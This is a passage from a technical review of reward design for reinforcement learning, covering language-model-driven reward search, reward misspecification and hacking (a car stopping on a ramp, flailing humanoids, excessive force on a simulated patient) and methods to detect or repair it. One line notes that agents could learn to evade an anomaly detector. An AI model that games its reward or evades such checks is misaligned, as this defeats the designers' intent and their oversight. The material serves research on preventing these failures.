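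Two of the six change how the search selects rewards. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) keeps several separate populations of rewards instead of a single winner, and the language model mutates and combines them. People compare videos of the trained agents, and the system converts their choices into Elo ratings like those in Capture the Flag. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that coarse signals such as success rates let agents complete a task in unintended ways. In their method, RDA, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, splits the instruction into subtasks and rates frames from each agent's attempt at them.

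| Method | What the model revises | What ranks the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The best reward so far | Task score |
| REvolve | Rewards from several populations | Human preferences, or task score in an automated version |
| R\* | The best reward, with terms swapped in from others | Task score |
| RF-Agent | Rewards on promising branches of a search tree | Task score |
| CARD | Its one current reward | Nothing |
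| RDA | The best reward so far | Ratings by a vision-language model |

None of the six methods searches over hyperparameters, and BIRD held them fixed within each group of tasks. Each search trained 40 agents, eight in each of five rounds, except CARD's. CARD writes one reward per round and trained only four agents. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

The 21 tasks came from four collections: Meta-World (a robot arm at a table), MuJoCo, Assistax (a robot arm that cares for a patient) and HumanoidBench (a two-legged robot that walks and crawls). REvolve did best on the first three and did worse than RDA on HumanoidBench. No other method had a consistent lead that chance couldn't explain. BIRD ran the automated version of REvolve, so REvolve's good result isn't evidence for the value of using human preferences.

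These comparisons used fixed hyperparameters, and some of the differences between methods might shrink if hyperparameters were tuned to each candidate reward. On Meta-World, the researchers used PPO at its library's default settings because a stronger learning algorithm solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. On an easy task, a better algorithm or better hyperparameters could therefore make careful reward design unnecessary.

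### Thirty design choices and two simple recipes

The researchers next switched on 30 design choices, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever they applied. They used nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four choices clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation
- giving it a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by whether agents succeeded at the task
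- keeping the snapshot of each agent from the moment when its return was highest

The last of these uses training return, but only to compare snapshots of one agent trained on a single reward, so inflating the reward weights can't improve a search's results.

A larger population, repeated ratings by the vision-language model and advice on reward engineering had no clear benefit. Adding separate populations to other methods didn't clearly help either, although REvolve, which performed best, uses them. With nine tasks, the experiment could have missed small effects. About one choice in 30 might also appear to help by chance even if none did.

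The researchers then tried to build a better method by changing RDA step by step. They tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped at one that scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1. This recipe, ERA-U, adds five things:

- The language model describes its design idea alongside the code.
- The vision-language model gives a continuous score, twice.
- It also sees the simulator's numerical data.
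- The search keeps each agent's best snapshot.
- A new reward replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

A second recipe, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal.

Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. The gain of 0.21 is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of many attempts on those four tasks. The ranking is better evidence, since it stayed the same when they excluded every task used during development.

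### Later rounds mostly tune weights

In all these searches, each further round brought less improvement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* argues that this is probably because most rewards written by language models are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients rather than the structure. So after the first round, the language model mostly does what Google's AutoRL used Bayesian optimisation for. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that Bayesian optimisation is better at this than a language model.

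To see how the rewards changed, the researchers measured their distance from the *reference reward*, the one that comes with each benchmark and that the language model never saw. Their measure, EPIC, removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards and then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a sample of moves:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for two rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, the best rewards from each round were between 0.2 and 0.3 from the reference, corresponding to correlations of roughly 0.92 and 0.82. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. A small distance also didn't predict good performance. The correlation between distance and ranking by score was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo.

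This is only indirect evidence that later rounds tune weights, because a reward could change a lot and stay the same distance from the reference. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, EPIC also ignores shaping and scale, so two rewards with an EPIC distance of zero could train very different agents.

Revising the reward mattered mainly on harder tasks. The researchers ran Eureka with a total of 16 candidate rewards, split in different ways from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), the single round did worst, so feedback between rounds was useful there.

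### What the scores missed

To check whether the benchmark scores reflected what the designers intended, two of the researchers who wrote the BIRD paper watched 257 clips of trained agents. They rated how completely each agent had done its task and, for most clips, how natural its movements looked. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

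| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlation on Assistax comes at least partly from the raters. The camera was often too far away to show whether a tool was touching the patient, so raters gave credit to arms that were in a plausible position but doing nothing useful. On HumanoidBench, the problem was mostly the reference reward, which is higher when the robot moves forward in a suitable posture. Robots learned to do this by flailing in ways that the raters didn't consider walking or crawling. The figure of 0.26 is also imprecise, because there were only two tasks and nearly all the human ratings were low.

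Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether this was an accident of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies. Most of the searches had ranked their HumanoidBench candidates by this same reference reward, so the outer loop did not select for walking properly.

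The raters agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. An odd gait may not matter to every designer, but one Assistax result is harder to excuse. A robot that was supposed to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Assistax also provides a separate reward for human preferences, on which the robot did poorly, but the search didn't use it.

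Ma and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2023. They replaced the automatic reflection with a person's comments on what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running. The resulting humanoid ran a bit slower than the one from the original search, but its gait looked safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

RDA's vision-language model could in principle replace these human judgements. In the BIRD study, though, the model's ratings became less reliable as the agents improved. Its average error on high-scoring agents was about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such ratings may not reliably distinguish a good agent from a very good one, and it can't penalise excessive force that doesn't show in the pictures.

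### Separating structure from numbers

If language models are better at proposing terms than at setting weights, a search can give the two jobs to different procedures. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R*, do this with preferences. Their method, R\*, keeps a population of reward programs, and the language model rewrites them while a separate step swaps terms between them. To set the numbers, the model writes several small critic programs that compare short stretches of recorded behaviour. The critics vote, and R\* keeps only the comparisons on which they largely agree. It then adjusts the reward's numbers so that the preferred stretch usually earns more, using the Bradley–Terry model:

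$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))}}$$

Suppose the critics prefer a stretch with a return of 3 to one with a return of 4. The current reward gives that preference a probability of 27%, and the adjustment changes the weights to raise it. The adjustment itself doesn't require training any agents, so it takes much less compute than testing each set of weights. But the critics also come from a language model, and they may all make the same mistake if it has misinterpreted the task.

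R\* ranks its candidate rewards by the benchmark score and doesn't tune the hyperparameters. Li and colleagues report that it beat strong competitors and human-designed rewards. At equal budgets in BIRD, however, it had no consistent lead over Eureka. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, R\* averaged 64% success on ten tasks with two robot hands, while Eureka averaged 79%. Both comparisons used other researchers' versions of R\*, which may have been less carefully tuned than the original.

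ROSKA (2025), another of the 14 methods in BIRD, comes slightly closer to a joint search because it changes a training setting together with the reward. It starts each new agent from a blend of the best earlier agent and a random network, and chooses the proportions by Bayesian optimisation over short training runs. It compares candidates by their benchmark score.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, avoid most of the weights altogether. Their language model breaks a task into subtasks and writes a function Φ that measures progress through them. The reward uses this function as a potential and adds a bonus for success:

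$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + r_{\text{bonus}}\,\mathbb{I}(s_{t+1})$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the new state meets the success condition and 0 otherwise. A badly written progress function can therefore slow learning but can't make circling more profitable than finishing, provided the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. On two difficult tasks with robot arms, success was close to 100%, while the other methods stayed below 15%.

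The method has no outer search, so it does not rank candidates. All methods in the comparison used the same training settings. The shaping does not fix a poor success condition.

### Searching more widely

Eureka also keeps the agent's observations fixed, while LIMEN (2026) varies them along with the reward. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, each LIMEN candidate is a program that produces both a reward and an *observation map*, which determines what information the agent receives. The two can depend on each other. For example, a bonus for staying centred on a button is hard to learn from if the agent can't observe where the button is.

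LIMEN sorts candidate programs into bins by their complexity and the number of observations they use, then keeps the program with the best benchmark score in each bin as a source of later candidates. A simple program can therefore survive even if a complicated one scores slightly higher. The candidates include no hyperparameters. The BIRD paper leaves LIMEN out of its comparison because of LIMEN's specialised design, so LIMEN's performance at an equal budget is unknown.

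*Beyond Scripted Search*, from September 2026, gives the language model more evidence to work from. The paper reports that in one tree search over rewards, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in any later prompt, so their training runs were almost wasted. The paper's system, ARBO, gives a coding agent the full record of every candidate, with its score, the history of each reward term and any error messages. The agent searches these files with ordinary software tools, keeps notes on possible causes of failure, and writes the next batch of candidates.

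ARBO's coding agent has no control over the program that trains and scores candidate rewards, so it can't edit its own results. A simple schedule, also outside the agent's control, determines when it abandons the current best reward and starts afresh. ARBO ranks candidates by the task metric and uses each benchmark's published training settings, so it doesn't search over hyperparameters.

On the ten tasks with two robot hands, each method had 128 candidates:

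| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Task success as the only reward | 1.4% |
| R\* | 64.0% |
| REvolve | 65.5% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ARBO | 91.8% |

The published improvement of 29.9% is over the average of the five competing searches. The improvement over Eureka, the best of them, is 16%. Each method's score is the best found during its search, so the scores are probably all a little too high. REvolve does worse than Eureka here but better in BIRD, which suggests that the ranking of search methods depends on the tasks and the language model.

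ARBO's advantage was largest in running a simulated power grid, where most of the other methods didn't complete a single test scenario. In traffic-signal control, where agents get feedback on delays at every step, all the methods ended at nearly the same level. ARBO also depends on a capable language model, and it gained almost nothing with one that doesn't reason before answering. Because its record contains only text, it can miss an agent that scores well by moving unnaturally, a weakness that earlier methods also showed in the human study.

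### When a higher reward meant worse tracking

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, had a Claude-based coding agent train a simulated four-legged robot to follow commanded speeds over rough ground. The humans set general directions, and the agent edited the reward, started and stopped training runs, and decided what to try next. It ran more than 70 experiments.

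The reward had one weight for matching the commanded forward and sideways speed and another for matching the commanded turning speed. The *velocity error*, which doesn't depend on any reward weight, measures how far the robot's actual speed is from the command. These are five of the later runs:

| Main change | Tracking weights | Average reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger tracking rewards | 7 and 3.5 | 168.4 | 0.270 |
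| Smaller reward for a regular gait | 7 and 3.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| Stronger penalties for bad posture | 7 and 3.5 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| Stronger penalty for uneven steps | 7 and 3.5 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| Even stronger tracking rewards | 8 and 4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The last run had the highest reward but the worst command tracking. Its tracking weights were raised from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4, which multiplies the tracking rewards by 8/7. Most of the reward came from tracking, and 153.4 × 8/7 is about 175, so the heavier weights can account for the entire increase. A search that selected on average reward would have chosen this run, but the coding agent used velocity error and kept the previous one.

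The difference in error between those two runs is 7%, and it isn't clear how much of that is chance. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the best configuration gave the same result in five runs. But the published repeats agree to the third decimal place, which suggests that they all used the same seed. If so, they don't show how much the result would vary with different seeds.

The systematic search covered only reward weights. The coding agent also switched between two learning methods, but there is no sign that it tuned settings such as the learning rate. It changed the number of robots simulated in parallel to find out why the simulator kept freezing. It eventually traced the freezes to ground with boxes and stairs, which it replaced with smoother slopes and bumps. All five runs in the table used the smoother ground, so their low velocity errors don't show that the robot could cope with stairs.

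## Traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators: better optimisation of a wrong reward

Khandelwal and Gupta's coding agent could reject a robot that had a high reward but tracked its commands badly, because the agent could also check the velocity error. Designers often have only the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens in that case when the reward is flawed and agents get better at maximising it. For each task, the researchers wrote a *true reward*, representing what the designers wanted, and a proxy with a deliberate error. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them on both rewards.

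In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among a larger number of simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where a road narrows from four lanes to one. In the pandemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent can move up or down each day between five levels of social-distancing rules. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulator, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

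### Nine proxies

The proxy rewards are wrong in three ways. Some give the right terms the wrong weights. Some measure the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. Others have the wrong scope, such as measuring speed on only part of the road.

| Simulator | Error | Proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
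| Traffic | Weight | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Quantity | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Weight | Health cost too small | No |
| Pandemic | Quantity | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Weight | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No |
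| Riverraid | Quantity | Survival without shooting in place of game score | No |
| Glucose | Quantity | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes, without a sudden shift |

Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five with other errors. Nine hand-made proxies are too few for a general rule, but the pattern is plausible because a penalty that is too small still discourages the behaviour a little, while a missing one doesn't.

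### The car that wouldn't merge

Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the agents' neural networks, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. When the proxy reward was average speed, agents with small networks learned to merge from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the stopped car never reached its destination.

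Simple numbers show how both things can happen at once. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each has a kilometre to go, and the simulation ends after ten minutes:

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed (proxy) | 20 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average commute | 50 s | 67 s |

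Stopping raises the proxy by 19% but lengthens the average commute by a third. In a longer simulation, the average commute would be even longer, while the average speed would stay at 23.8.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later measured the damage in the same simulator. A policy that imitated ordinary human driving had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands; higher is better). Policies trained with PPO to maximise average speed had a median true reward of −57.38, about 25 times as bad. Policies trained on the true reward reached −0.93, so PPO could solve the task when it had the right reward.

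In the pandemic simulator, agents with larger networks tightened the rules earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. The true reward also included a political penalty, because people may resist restrictions imposed before they see signs of an outbreak.

In the glucose simulator, whether better optimisation led to a worse result depends more on whose goal is used. Agents with larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost of treatment, as seen by a patient with little money. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved, but many other patients would choose the more expensive treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped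 the two rewards in their version, making health the goal and cost the proxy.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other things:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid with too small a penalty for jerky movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had done no harm with this kind of error.
- **Action resolution.** Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulator, while the proxy stayed about the same.
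- **Observation noise.** More testing in the pandemic simulator gave the agent a clearer view of infections. The true reward tended to fall slightly, with no clear change in the proxy.

A hyperparameter search often changes network size and training time. For example, Google's office-robot search tuned layer sizes, and Hyperband trains configurations for different lengths of time. Action resolution and observation noise are usually part of the environment, so most searches don't change them. Pan and colleagues took most other hyperparameters from published code and didn't study how the learning rate or discount factor affects reward hacking.

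### Why behaviour can change suddenly

In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. In the traffic example, this is probably because the strategies between merging and stopping are worse than either. A car that merges more slowly makes the traffic behind it brake harder, which lowers the average speed. Only a car that stays off the highway lets the others go faster. An agent that improves its merging in small steps may never discover that stopping raises the average speed, while a more capable agent may discover this and switch entirely to stopping.

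A designer who watches the true reward improve up to that point gets no warning of the drop. Checking whether the proxy and true reward usually rise together doesn't help much either. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 episodes, for agents early in training and at the end of it. It was clearly positive in most cases, including some with reward hacking, and negative only for the merge with average speed as its proxy.

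### What better tuning does to a wrong reward

*Optimisation pressure* is a loose term for how thoroughly training and search explore ways to raise a score. If an outer search ranks agents by average speed, it will favour any setting that helps an agent learn to raise that average by stopping on the ramp. That setting could be a larger network, longer training or a better learning rate.

Laidlaw and colleagues tuned PPO's hyperparameters mainly to make sure that it optimised the proxy well and that reward hacking occurred when they did nothing to prevent it. Someone who tuned PPO using only the proxy to measure success would look for the same settings, without knowing that they led to a blocked ramp.

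If the search ranks agents by commute time instead, it will reject the agents that stop. But the training reward is still wrong, so the search may select a small network or a short training run that leaves the agent too weak to exploit the error. The same reward could fail once someone trains a larger network on it.

A joint search with a sound task metric can also change the reward. It could raise a lane-change penalty that was too small, but it couldn't add a missing term for political cost. The joint search on Wipe ranked robots by the dirt they removed, whereas most searches on HumanoidBench ranked them by the faulty reward itself.

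### When a proxy can be hacked

Is there any proxy that a designer can optimise without this risk? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict answer. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

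Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. If the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom, and the robot makes a fixed choice to clean each room or leave it, the proxy is unhackable. Any change that raises the proxy adds at least one clean room and loses at most the kitchen, so the true reward cannot fall. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns a higher true reward.

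The result changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the two-room proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic every time, it scores 1 on both. The proxy rises while the true reward falls, so even the two-room proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for nearly any proxy reward, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, the only exceptions are when the two rewards rank every policy in the same order or when one of them gives every policy the same return. A return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and outside these exceptions some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Potential-based shaping is safe because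 it doesn't change the ranking. The theorem applies to PPO and SAC because they normally learn stochastic policies. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem either.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't a copy of the true ranking. The trained agents from an outer search form such a set, but the designer writing the reward doesn't yet know which agents those will be.

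The definition is also strict, because a single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if no training run would go from one to the other. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show how often optimising a proxy does harm.

### Where the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward in small problems. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The researchers generated grids, trees and random environments, drew a true reward for each, and paired it with proxies at various distances. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased.

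Karwowski and colleagues adjusted optimisation pressure in two ways, one of which was to change the size of an entropy bonus like the one in SAC. A smaller bonus increases the pressure to maximise the reward. A larger reward scale has the same effect in SAC, so a search that tunes it also changes this pressure. They also report that the falls were less severe for agents that looked less far ahead, so the discount factor matters too.

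They explain the fall geometrically, treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state. The points for all policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which its return rises fastest. θ is the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then along that face.

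In two dimensions, with both rewards scaled to a length of 1, the effect is easy to calculate. If a face turns the path away from the proxy's direction by an angle φ, the proxy rises by cos φ per unit of movement. The true reward changes by cos(θ + φ) if the path turns away from it, or by cos(θ − φ) if the path turns towards it. With θ = 45°:

| Turn φ | Change in proxy | Change in true reward, turning away | Change in true reward, turning towards |
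|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.97 |

The true reward can start to fall once θ + φ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ falling below sin θ. This gives the early-stopping rule. Training should stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

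The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of movement, where η is the policy's point in the solid. On the right, $\lVert M R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the proxy's length, counting only directions in which a policy can move. In the example, this length is 1 and the threshold is 0.71, so training stops at the 60° turn.

A designer who knows only the size of θ can't tell which column of true-reward changes applies. If the path is turning towards the true reward, stopping at 60° gives up a gain of 0.97 per unit. In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward, but by giving up such gains it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

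The rule needs an upper limit on θ, and if that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. It also needs the visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in a large simulator. The optimality result assumes that the proxy's gain per unit of movement shrinks as training proceeds. If the gain doesn't shrink, training may stop at a worse point than necessary, but the true reward still won't fall.

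### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a *base policy* that the designer already considers acceptable, such as an imitation of human drivers. They require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation, $r$, over the situations the base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy but getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. This definition applies to what a particular trained policy does, unlike the one by Skalse and colleagues.

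In normal traffic, higher average speeds do go with shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their driving contains no examples in which the relationship breaks down. An optimised policy can leave this familiar territory, and Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that depends on how far it goes:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

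Each Δ is a reward's improvement over the base policy, and each σ is that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they visit and the actions they take there. It grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. The bound applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does.

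Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have improved by at least (1 − 0.85)/0.8, or about 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

The method therefore trains the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty, $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. It estimates the $\chi^2$ divergence from the output of a second neural network, which is trained to tell the two policies' experience apart.

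A simpler penalty would compare only the actions that the two policies choose in the same situation. Language-model training commonly uses a penalty of this kind. In the glucose simulator, though, a policy can give slightly less insulin at every step and still look similar to the base policy, even as the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, with higher values better:

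| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with the χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalising actions that differ from the base policy's worked in the traffic simulator but made almost no difference in the other two. Training with the χ² penalty produced better policies than the base policy in all three. In the pandemic simulator, however, it closed only a small part of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, perhaps because much better policies differ a lot from the base policy.

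The penalty also adds a hyperparameter, λ. The table shows each penalty at its best λ, apparently chosen using the true reward, which a designer may not be able to measure. In traffic, the median was −54.35 at λ = 0.00001 and −1.35 at 0.00002, another sudden change of behaviour. Results at 0.00002 still varied widely between seeds, so some agents probably stopped on the ramp. Choosing a much stronger penalty to be safe worked in traffic, where λ = 0.0002 gave −1.85. But in the glucose simulator, the strongest penalty tested gave −113.3, worse than the base policy, while a fifth of that strength gave −47.5.

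Under the theory, the recommended setting is $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Estimating $r$ requires scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour by the true reward. An outer search that ranked agents by the proxy would not help choose $\lambda$, because it would tend to select the weakest penalty.

### Detecting a bad policy

A trusted policy can also be used to check agents after training. Pan and colleagues built a test called Polynomaly from 74 trained policies, about half of them problematic, on five tasks. A detector runs an unknown policy and repeatedly measures how far its action probabilities are from those of the trusted policy in the same situation. Its score is either the average or the range of these distances.

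The percentages below show how often a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and error in the proxy | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured near the merge only | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed for commute time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
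| Narrowing road, wrong weight | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector did little better than guessing on at least one task, and a designer wouldn't know beforehand which to use. The percentages are also imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. The insulin example suggests that one reason the detectors failed is that small differences in actions can add up to very different outcomes. If designers added a detector to the training reward, agents might also learn to evade it.

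### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the reward itself. Their method keeps the hand-written proxy and learns a correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction starts at zero. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and records episodes from this agent and from a reference policy. A person says which episode in each pair is better, and the method adjusts $g$ to fit the answers.

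Many corrections can fit the same answers. In the earlier traffic example, stopping has an average speed of 23.8 and merging has 20, but the person prefers merging. The correction could make merging worth more or stopping worth less. The method favours the second, because a proxy usually causes trouble by giving too much reward to bad behaviour. It therefore penalises changes to the preferred episode's reward, and changes to either episode's reward when the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. These penalties shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of imperfect rewards, identifies this kind of excess reward as the harmful kind.

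The tests covered the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The alternatives included learning a reward entirely from comparisons and using the penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues. After two corrections, the new method did better than every alternative on three of the four tasks. In traffic, it did about as well as learning the reward entirely from comparisons. Each result is an average over only three seeds.

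The tomato grid shows why the reference policy is useful. Standing at a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the proxy rewards it highly. An earlier correction method compared only episodes from its own agents, which all headed for the sprinkler. It learned from these comparisons to value the tomatoes along the way, and its agents never explored the rest of the grid. Episodes from a reference policy can show other possible behaviour. The policy doesn't have to be good, since the new method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

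The method needs many comparisons from someone who can judge whole episodes. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic simulator, 1,521 in the glucose simulator and 6,241 in the pandemic simulator. At one comparison a minute, a single pandemic round would take a person 104 hours. The researchers generated the judgements from the true reward, with some random errors, and real experts might make more systematic mistakes.

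They also trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had trained agents during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but eventually got worse in the glucose simulator. A designer who repairs a reward and then tunes the hyperparameters may therefore need to collect more comparisons using episodes from the newly tuned agents.

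## Training language models: reward-model scores, length terms and KL penalties

Comparisons between episodes corrected a hand-written reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but in language-model training they often supply the whole reward. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and one complete answer is an episode.

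In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer instead, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Designers often add terms for length or format, which need weights as the lander's tilt penalty did.

### β as a reward weight and a hyperparameter

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it has learned from a limited number of comparisons. Training therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

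$$r(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $R$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The logarithm, averaged over answers from $\pi$, is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models. If training has made an answer eight times as likely, the logarithm is 2.08, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.21 points.

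The coefficient β is the weight on this penalty in the reward, but in practice researchers also treat it as a hyperparameter, listing and tuning it alongside the learning rate and batch size.

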